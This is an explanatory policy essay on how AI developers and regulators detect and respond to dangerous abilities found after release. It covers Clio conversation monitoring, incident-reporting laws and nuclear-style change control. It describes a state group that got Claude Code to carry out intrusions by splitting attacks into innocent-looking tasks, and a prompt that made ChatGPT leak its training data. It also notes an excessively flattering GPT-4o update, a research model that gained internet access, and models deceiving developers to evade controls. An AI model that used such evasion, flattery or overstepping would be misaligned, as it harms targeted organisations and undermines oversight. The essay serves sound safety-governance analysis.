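Companies that run models on their own servers can access users' conversations, but their staff can't read millions of them a day, and users wouldn't want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Anthropic's models do the reading. One model summarises the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see only groups that include enough accounts and conversations, after another check for private information.

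The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, a company could analyse 10 million conversations a day for about $4,900.

Clio can find uses that nobody had thought of because, unlike the graders that OpenAI ran on ChatGPT conversations, it doesn't need a list of misbehaviours to look for. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Its staff knew they couldn't predict every risk, so they ran Clio on conversations in which the model used this ability. Clio also found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned.

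The company also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. An AI grader scored how worrying each conversation was, and staff looked for groups where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes. These results depend on the grader being right, since the researchers treated its scores as correct.

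Clio is much worse at finding rare uses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. With that minimum, a use would have to account for one in 2,000 conversations to appear in the results of a 100,000-conversation run. If there were 10 million conversations a day, nearly 5,000 of them could involve a use that never appeared.

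Anthropic removes Clio's minimum cluster size for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't reliably find a single case of extreme misuse or prove that a behaviour is absent.

The published results also exclude all business customers, including companies that build on the model through its API. Anthropic runs safety investigations on some of that traffic, but not for certain customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data. The hypothetical coding agent could therefore be partly or wholly missing from the analysis. Even if the model's developer saw the agent's commands, it might not know that one of them had wiped a live database.

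Log monitoring has caught some serious misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group that had built a scaffold around Claude Code. According to the company, the group targeted about 30 organisations, broke into a few of them, and had Claude do 80% to 90% of the work. The group split the attacks into small tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic learned what the scaffold could do only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

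### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, relies mostly on news stories. Its editors group stories about the same event into one incident. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The FDA's database holds more than 32 million reports on drugs.

Journalists decide which events become news, so the database is more likely to include a faked video of a celebrity than a small firm's deleted files. The 56% rise could mean that AI caused more harm, that more people used it, or that reporters became more interested. Publicity distorts drug reports too, but drug regulators also receive millions of reports that companies are legally required to send.

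The database accepts near misses as well as harms, but a new scaffold that doubles a model's hacking score would not usually count as either. An incident database is therefore a poor place to look for new abilities.

### A flaw that outsiders found

In 2023 a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced passages copied from its training data, including people's contact details. For about $200, the team collected more than 10,000 different passages.

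ChatGPT had memorised some of its training data before its release. Standard methods had extracted very little of it, because OpenAI had trained the model to respond as a chat assistant. A new method raised the rate of leakage about 150 times. By then, millions of people had been using ChatGPT for months, and OpenAI had apparently not noticed the problem. The researchers who found it told OpenAI on 30 August and published their results in November, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix.

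This worked because the researchers chose to look for the problem and then to wait before publishing it. OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the model's answers when it began in April 2023. In 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop suspending accounts or threatening legal action over good-faith safety research.

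Companies make stronger promises if they have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety part of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI (GPAI). They agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A company need not give this access for a model it considers as safe as one already assessed.

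### Scanning for new scaffolds and testing again

Many improvements to released models appear in public. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch the leaderboards of benchmarks for AI agents, along with GitHub, research papers and social media, and retest their released models when a new technique appears.

Poetiq, a small company, built a scaffold around other companies' models. In late 2025 it used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to score 54% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize benchmark of visual puzzles. The model scored 31% by itself, and Google's own stronger version, which reasoned for longer, scored 45%. Poetiq announced its method within days of the model's release, so anyone at Google following the benchmark could have learned about it almost at once.

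Scanning finds techniques that people want credit for, but the Chinese group didn't post its scaffold on a leaderboard. Popular benchmarks also mostly measure harmless skills, so a developer who reads about a better scaffold for puzzles still has to test whether it helps with hacking.

Scheduled retests don't depend on anyone noticing a new technique, but they are slow. If a developer tests every six months and new scaffolds appear at random times, a scaffold will be available for three months on average before the next test. Many scaffolds will appear after the developer has moved its best engineers to a newer model, while customers are still using the old one.

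### Counting uses

Drug regulators usually know how many reports of harm they have received but not how many people took the drug. A company that hosts a model has the opposite problem. It can count every call because it bills for them, but it rarely hears about the harm.

Suppose the coding agent makes 10 million calls a day and customers report 20 deleted databases in a month. That is one report per 15 million calls. If an average task takes 100 calls, it is one report per 150,000 tasks, which is a more useful figure because customers care about tasks. But if customers fail to report 94% of cases, the median in the studies of drug reactions, the true rate would be about one deletion per 9,000 tasks.

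A company can also estimate how common a particular use is by sampling. If it checks 100,000 random conversations and finds no attempts at hacking, it can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 3 in 100,000 conversations involve hacking. With 10 million conversations a day, there could still be up to 300 that involve hacking. The estimate is valid only if the company can recognise hacking that the attacker has disguised, as the Chinese group did.

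Nobody can count the uses of published weights. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads, but that figure doesn't show how many people use them, because a program may download the same file every night and a single copy may serve a million users or none.

Cloud companies could supply part of the missing information because many people run published models on rented computers. Goemans and colleagues suggest looking for unusual patterns of computing, such as the heavy use needed to search large amounts of code for security flaws. They doubt that misuse would always stand out from ordinary work, and they note that critics consider identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules. They think the methods are most promising when combined. For example, a sudden rise in computing together with a warning from a classifier might justify checking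 selected logs.

### Treating a weakened claim as an incident

Most reporting systems need somebody to decide whether an event is serious enough to report. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests that developers of advanced models settle much of this question before release by writing a safety case arguing that the model doesn't threaten national security. They would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that case, within 24 hours of discovering it. A government agency could help contain the threat, investigate the cause, and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

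For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert attack the electricity grid by intercepting its communications. If the developer finds such a person using the model for that purpose, the claim is false and the event is reportable, even if the attack fails.

Ortega models this on other dangerous industries, which report faults long before they cause harm. In 2024 the operator of Millstone Unit 3 told the NRC that a secondary containment barrier had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign of a meltdown, but the plant would have needed the barrier if one had happened.

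The proposal compares this approach with the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which counts an event as a serious hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" harm such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. That definition includes near misses, but during an emergency a company's staff would have to judge what is plausible, perhaps without an expert on water systems or power grids. If they have already written down their claims, they only have to check the event against those claims.

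The rule could also cover new abilities that haven't harmed anyone. Suppose the developer of the coding agent's model claims that a small criminal group with $50,000 and three months couldn't use the model to break into well-defended servers. If a researcher then publishes a scaffold that lets the model do this for $2,000, the claim is no longer credible, and the developer would have to report the result the next day. Ortega's examples involve malicious users, but the phrase "any event" is broad enough to include the researcher's result.

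The rule would give developers a reason to make as few claims as possible, since each claim could lead to a report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review safety cases before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk. This would close the loophole, but it would bring back some of the judgement the proposal was meant to remove, because staff would have to decide what is unacceptable.

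The proposal also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. If a new prompt raises a model's hacking score from 20% to 21% and the danger level is 50%, the claim is very slightly weaker. A developer that reported every such result might send the agency several a week. The proposal also doesn't settle what should happen with published weights, or how hard a developer has to look for such evidence. The last question may matter most, because the 24 hours begin only when a developer discovers the event, so a developer that never looks will have little to report.

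### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. The code of practice sets deadlines that run from when a company learns that its model was involved:

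| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

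California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Three of the law's four types of incident require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered weights, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model's weights were stolen but nobody was hurt, the developer would therefore not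 have to report the theft under this law, but would have to report it within five days under the EU code.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text closely follows California's law. The two laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act is therefore unlikely to require reports of new abilities that have caused no harm.

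Neither of the laws in force imposes a general duty to report such abilities within a fixed time of discovering them. The EU code comes closest, as it requires signatories to write a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and to update it if they have reason to believe that the explanation no longer holds. The European Commission's examples of such reasons include new tools, more computing at the time of use, and better testing methods. A scaffold that gave a model a dangerous ability could easily qualify.

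The deadline is weak, though, because a company only has to finish the update in "a reasonable amount of time". It must then send the updated report to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. It must finish the update before release only when it has deliberately changed the model itself. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities have not changed or one of two other exceptions applies.

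California's government might learn about a model's new ability indirectly. Large developers must send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also follow their own published safety policies or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its policy to tell the government about dangerous abilities, the state could enforce that promise.

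*Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared AI companies' promises to notify governments about dangerous models, and few were firm enough to rely on. Anthropic had committed to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind's policy said only that the company "aims to share information" with the authorities if a model reached a critical level of ability and posed an unmitigated risk. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking such a policy.

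The public can't yet judge how well these duties work. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets a due date of 1 January 2027 for the first anonymised summary. Under the EU code, companies publish summaries of their policies and Model Reports where this helps to reduce risk, but not their incident reports.

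California's duty also covers fewer models than its drafters probably expected, because it applies only to models above the 10^26 training threshold. In January 2026 the only publicly known developers of such models were xAI and OpenAI, according to Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold, according to the December essay by its chief science officer, Kaplan. If one of those models injured someone, the law would encourage but not require Anthropic to report the injury.

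## Deciding when a discovery reopens the safety assessment

When a developer learns that its model can do something dangerous that its tests missed, someone has to decide whether the model's safety assessment still holds. Nuclear operators face a similar decision whenever they want to change a plant. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear rules, which dates from 1962, lets them make the change without the NRC's approval unless it could undermine the agency's reasons for licensing the plant.

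### The eight criteria

The operator first decides whether the alteration counts as a change. The current eCFR text defines a change as an addition, modification or removal that affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant can perform it. New bearings in a pump might count even if the safety analysis report never mentions bearings, because the pump's performance depends on them.

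The operator then checks the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the licence itself. An alteration that requires new limits also requires a licence amendment, so the NRC has to approve it in advance. The operator needs an amendment for any other change that would do at least one of the following:

1. make an accident in the safety analysis more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely
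3. make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the analysis
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the analysis
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding
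8. depart from the calculation methods behind the analysis

If none of these applies, the operator writes down its reasons and makes the change. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a summary of the changes it has made this way.

Without the last criterion, an operator could adopt a more forgiving calculation and then use it to show that a riskier change was acceptable. The fifth criterion covers only new types of accident. When the NRC rewrote the rule in 1999, it explained that these must be credible under the assumptions of the original analysis, such as one random equipment failure. The criterion excludes sequences that need several independent failures. It also excludes new causes of accidents already in the analysis, though a new cause may make an accident more frequent.

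### How much is minimal?

Before 1999, operators needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read strictly, this covered any increase, and the NRC concluded that it burdened the industry without clear safety benefits. Under the new wording, operators can mostly judge frequency and likelihood without calculating them. For example, replacing a motor-driven valve with an air-driven one would usually be acceptable if the new valve met the same requirements for quality and backup power.

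For radiation doses, the agency gave a formula. The largest increase that counts as minimal is

0.1 × (regulatory limit − current calculated dose)

and the new dose must also stay within any lower guideline for that accident. In one of the NRC's examples, an accident during fuel handling would give someone at the plant's boundary a thyroid dose of 50 rem, where the limit is 300 and the guideline is 75. An alteration that raised the dose to 70 rem would be minimal, because the increase of 20 is less than the permitted 25. Raising it from 25 to 65 rem would need approval, although the final dose is lower, because the increase of 40 is more than the permitted 27.5.

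The permitted increase shrinks as a plant approaches the limit. If no lower guideline applied, ten successive changes that each used the full permitted increase would leave about 35% of the original margin, and more such changes would never use it all up.

An AI developer could borrow this formula. Suppose it considers a hacking score of 50% dangerous and its model scored 20%. Increases of up to 3 percentage points would be minimal, so a new prompt that raised the score to 21% would not reopen the assessment, but a scaffold that raised it to 40% would. The formula would help developers decide how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, which Ortega's reporting proposal does not specify.

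Such a small increase is hard to measure, though. With one attempt at each of 20 practice servers, the standard error of a score near 20% is about 9 points. Testers would need about 1,600 independent attempts to reduce it to 1 point. They would also have to keep a running total of the increases, because several companies could each add 3 points without knowing about the others.

### The 2026 proposal

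The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let operators use numbers for the first two criteria as well. An operator could calculate how much a change adds to the expected frequency of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. Guidance cited in the proposal treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year as very small.

The operator's risk model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must already have accepted the model for another use. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and the plant's layers of defence. The other six criteria would stay in place, and operators could keep using their judgement. In 1999 the NRC decided against using risk assessments this way because the rule concerned design basis events, while the assessments also covered severe accidents beyond the design basis.

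Analysts have refined the risk models of existing plants for decades, so it makes sense to use them to judge ordinary alterations. But a risk model includes only the failure sequences that analysts have put into it. An alteration that created a sequence missing from the model could appear to add no risk, so keeping the fifth criterion matters.

No AI developer has a risk model with a comparable record. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a method that sorts likelihoods into nine bands, but most of the bands are too wide to show a minimal increase.

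The other half of the proposal may be more useful for AI. At present, operators often need an amendment to adopt a more accurate calculation method. Under the proposal, they could switch methods themselves if the NRC had approved their programme for checking that a method is credible. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the agency calling this a shift to "structured processes rather than fixed requirements". Tests of AI models go out of date within months, so a regulator could approve a developer's procedure for validating new tests instead of approving each test.

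The eight criteria also "may not readily apply" to plants whose licences rely more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, according to a June 2026 guide described in PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. Operators of these plants may have to request exemptions and propose their own licence conditions. An AI safety case that relies on probabilities might need its own criteria for the same reason.

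### Applying the criteria to the coding agent

Suppose the developer of the chat assistant held a licence with these conditions, and its red team got the model to break into 1 of 20 practice servers. Months later, the company behind the coding agent built a new scaffold, and with it the same model broke into 14 of the 20.

| Criterion | Example for the coding agent | Can anyone judge it? |
|---|---|---|
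| 1. Accident more frequent | more break-ins with the model's help | Partly. Testers can measure success per attempt but not how many people will try. |
| 2. Malfunction more likely | the misuse classifier misses more attacks because the scaffold splits them into small steps | Partly. Testers can measure this only for techniques they know. |
| 3. Accident worse | each break-in reaches more machines | Hardly. No agreed unit of harm exists, like the rem for radiation. |
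| 4. Malfunction worse | a request that the classifier misses leads to a working attack instead of written advice | Partly. The harm is clearly worse, but nobody can say by how much. |
| 5. New type of accident | the agent attacks a neighbouring server to finish its task | Yes, if the developer has listed the types it considered. |
| 6. Malfunction with a new result | a misunderstood request deletes a database instead of producing a bad answer | Yes, on the same condition. |
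| 7. Barrier limit exceeded | the agent can reach live servers that the assessment ruled out | Yes, if the assessment set limits on access. |
| 8. New evaluation method | the developer retests the model with a different scaffold or grader | Yes. The developer can compare the two set-ups. |

The agent clearly meets the fifth and sixth criteria, because the original hazard list covered only bad answers in a chat window. Meeting one criterion is enough, so the developer would need a new approval. The developer could work this out without knowing the limits of what the model can do, which makes the rule more workable for AI than it first appears.

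The same two criteria would also apply too often. An agent that gains access to email can send a message to the wrong person, which is a malfunction with a new result. A developer with 10,000 business customers might need thousands of approvals a year. The NRC can handle the amendments it receives because the US has fewer than a hundred power reactors and their operators change them slowly. An AI developer could define broader types, such as "a harmful change to any system the agent can write to", but some new hazards would then be classed as old ones.

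The rule also applies only to changes, and when customers discover a more effective prompt, the weights and scaffold stay as they were. The NRC faced a similar problem when plants turned out to differ from their safety analysis reports, which it calls "de facto" changes. Because an operator can't get prior approval for something that has already happened, the agency treats correcting the report as the proposed change and requires any necessary approval before the operator closes the issue. A developer could follow the same procedure by either removing the newly discovered ability or revising its safety case to explain why the ability is acceptable.

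The rules for errors in cooling calculations offer another way to deal with discoveries in an unchanged system. The NRC's July proposal includes an optional version that would give operators 60 days to report a significant error, instead of the current 30. Sixty days would be a long time to leave a dangerous scaffold unreported if anyone can download it.

### When someone else makes the change

Section 50.59 applies to whoever holds the operating licence. This works for reactors because outsiders can't modify someone else's reactor. In the example, the developer holds the licence but has changed nothing, while the company that built the scaffold has no licence. That company couldn't apply the criteria anyway without the developer's safety analysis.

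Anyone other than the manufacturer who wants to make a major change to an aircraft's design needs a separate approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), called a supplemental type certificate. The applicant must show that the altered aircraft still meets the relevant safety requirements. An equivalent rule for AI would require anyone who builds an agent on another developer's model to get their own approval, starting from the model's published limits.

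Such approvals can still miss how the new part interacts with the old design. In 1998 a Swissair MD-11 crashed off Nova Scotia after a fire above the cockpit ceiling, killing all 229 people on board. Another company had installed the aircraft's in-flight entertainment system under a supplemental certificate. Canadian investigators found that the system's power supply was incompatible with the aircraft's emergency procedures, because the switch meant to cut cabin power didn't turn the system off. They linked the fire to arcing in the system's wiring but could not fully establish how it began.

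Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25 operations.

Very few modifications come close to the Commission's threshold, because fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute. A scaffold requires no training, so it can never reach the threshold. The company behind the coding agent may have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, but it wouldn't become the model's provider however much its scaffold improved the model. The threshold measures training compute, which is a poor guide to whether a company has added a dangerous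 ability.

### Planning for changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices in the US can get some changes approved in advance. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. Since a 2022 law, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the plan and the results meet the plan's criteria.

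For example, a company might have software that finds tumours in scans from two makes of scanner and plan to extend it to six. For each new make, it would have to test the software on a set number of scans and show that it missed no more tumours than before. If one make failed the test, the company could not use the plan to add it.

An AI developer could write a similar plan for larger token budgets or a fixed set of new tools. The plan could also let customers build scaffolds from those tools if the resulting systems stayed below a set score on hacking tests. But the FDA expects planned changes to be specific and to keep the device within its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A plan also can't cover an ability that nobody expects. Such a plan would mainly reduce routine reviews, leaving regulators more time to assess unexpected abilities.

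Dynamic safety cases address unexpected discoveries more directly. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed that developers of advanced AI connect the claims in a safety case to measurements updated throughout the model's life. When a measurement crosses its threshold, software marks the claims that depend on it, and people review them.

The developer of the coding agent's model might support its claim about the criminal group that has $50,000 by measuring the success rate of the best public scaffold on practice servers and the price of computing. A new scaffold that raised the success rate from 5% to 70% would trigger a review the same day, no matter who built it. Starting from the evidence for a claim avoids the licence-holder problem because the developer doesn't need to know who changed what.

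Somebody still has to run the new scaffold against the practice servers, and a scaffold that a criminal group keeps secret won't affect the measurements. The developer also controls the thresholds, and could respond to an inconvenient result by raising one or choosing an easier test, just as a nuclear operator might be tempted to choose a more forgiving calculation. A regulator that wanted to rely on dynamic safety cases would need something like the eighth criterion.

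### Responding to a discovery

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive may require inspections, repairs or new operating limits, and nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying. It binds the airlines as well as the manufacturer. Since every copy of an AI model has the same weights, a regulator could use similar orders to reach every company that builds on a faulty model.

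An early response can be too weak, however. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for handling the problem. The FAA estimated internally that without a software fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded the fleet. US airlines could not fly passengers on it again until after a November 2020 directive required changes to the software and other equipment.

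The developer of a hosted model has a similar choice of responses, and it can apply most of them much faster. It can patch the model by training it further or adding a filter. It can also restore an earlier version, as OpenAI began to do in April 2025, three days after it finished releasing an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Restoring old weights is quick because the developer already has them. A new patch is riskier, since further training can change unrelated behaviour and a filter may block only the technique that revealed the problem. The developer should therefore assess the patch itself as a new change to the system.

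Narrowing access is also quick. The model's developer could cut off the coding agent's builder, remove network tools or require customers to verify their identity. This works best when a dangerous ability depends on a tool that few people need. If the ability is general programming skill, restricting it would take away most of what customers pay for. The developer may also have no way to remove a tool that runs on the customer's computer.

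A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but customers may depend on the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so much that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Businesses could face worse disruption, for example if a hospital's software stopped working. Some users would probably switch to a published model with fewer safeguards.

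Retesting shows whether the discovery changes the risk and whether a patch works. A developer can rerun an automated hacking test in hours, but imitating an attacker who has three months takes much longer. The developer therefore needs a rule for what to do until the results are in. The 737 MAX case is an argument for restricting access first when the evidence points to severe harm, then relaxing the restriction if later tests are reassuring.

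None of this works on published weights that people have already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and somebody put the weights on a file-sharing network about a week later. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in such a model can warn potential victims, help them repair their systems, and release a safer version, but users don't have to switch to it. A new assessment could affect the developer's next release but not the copies already in use, which is a reason to want a larger safety margin before publishing weights.

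### OpenAI's reviews between stages

A developer can make discoveries easier to handle by giving a model to more people in stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting a limited group of staff use a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company paused access, then used the failures to design new tests and improve its training. Because only employees had the model, the company could withdraw it without disrupting customers.

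In August, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes plans to secure its research environments and monitor models' reasoning more widely. In late September, the company went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" that will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

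OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the resulting system. The company now uses safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. During research, it keeps models in closed environments with no live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

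These reviews apply the main idea of change control to a model's users by requiring a new decision for each wider group. They are less useful once the model has reached the last group, because a customer who builds a new scaffold doesn't move the model to another stage, so no review is due. OpenAI also conducts the reviews itself, whereas a nuclear operator must persuade the NRC.

OpenAI has made other commitments for released models in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework also covers some models that only OpenAI's staff use, if they might get around human oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must revise its reports on a model if further training changes the model's abilities or if new integrations increase its risk. Integrations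 could include the coding agent, so this comes close to a rule for changes made by someone else, but OpenAI would first have to find out about them.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

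Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a nuclear licence, because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A customer's new scaffold isn't a release, so it probably wouldn't require a new approval. The government might use its power to block dangerous models, but it wouldn't have to. Section 50.59, by contrast, requires a nuclear operator to check whether a change needs the regulator's approval before making it.

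Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a discovery could not put a model in breach of one. The government could still use the blocking power, but it would have to decide case by case how much danger justified using it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might hear about a discovery early. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer that knew about a dangerous ability would then have a financial reason to reassess the model, even without a formal duty to reopen an approval. But this liability might not cover a criminal's deliberate use of the model to break into a server. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, and developers would probably have replaced many of today's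 models by then.
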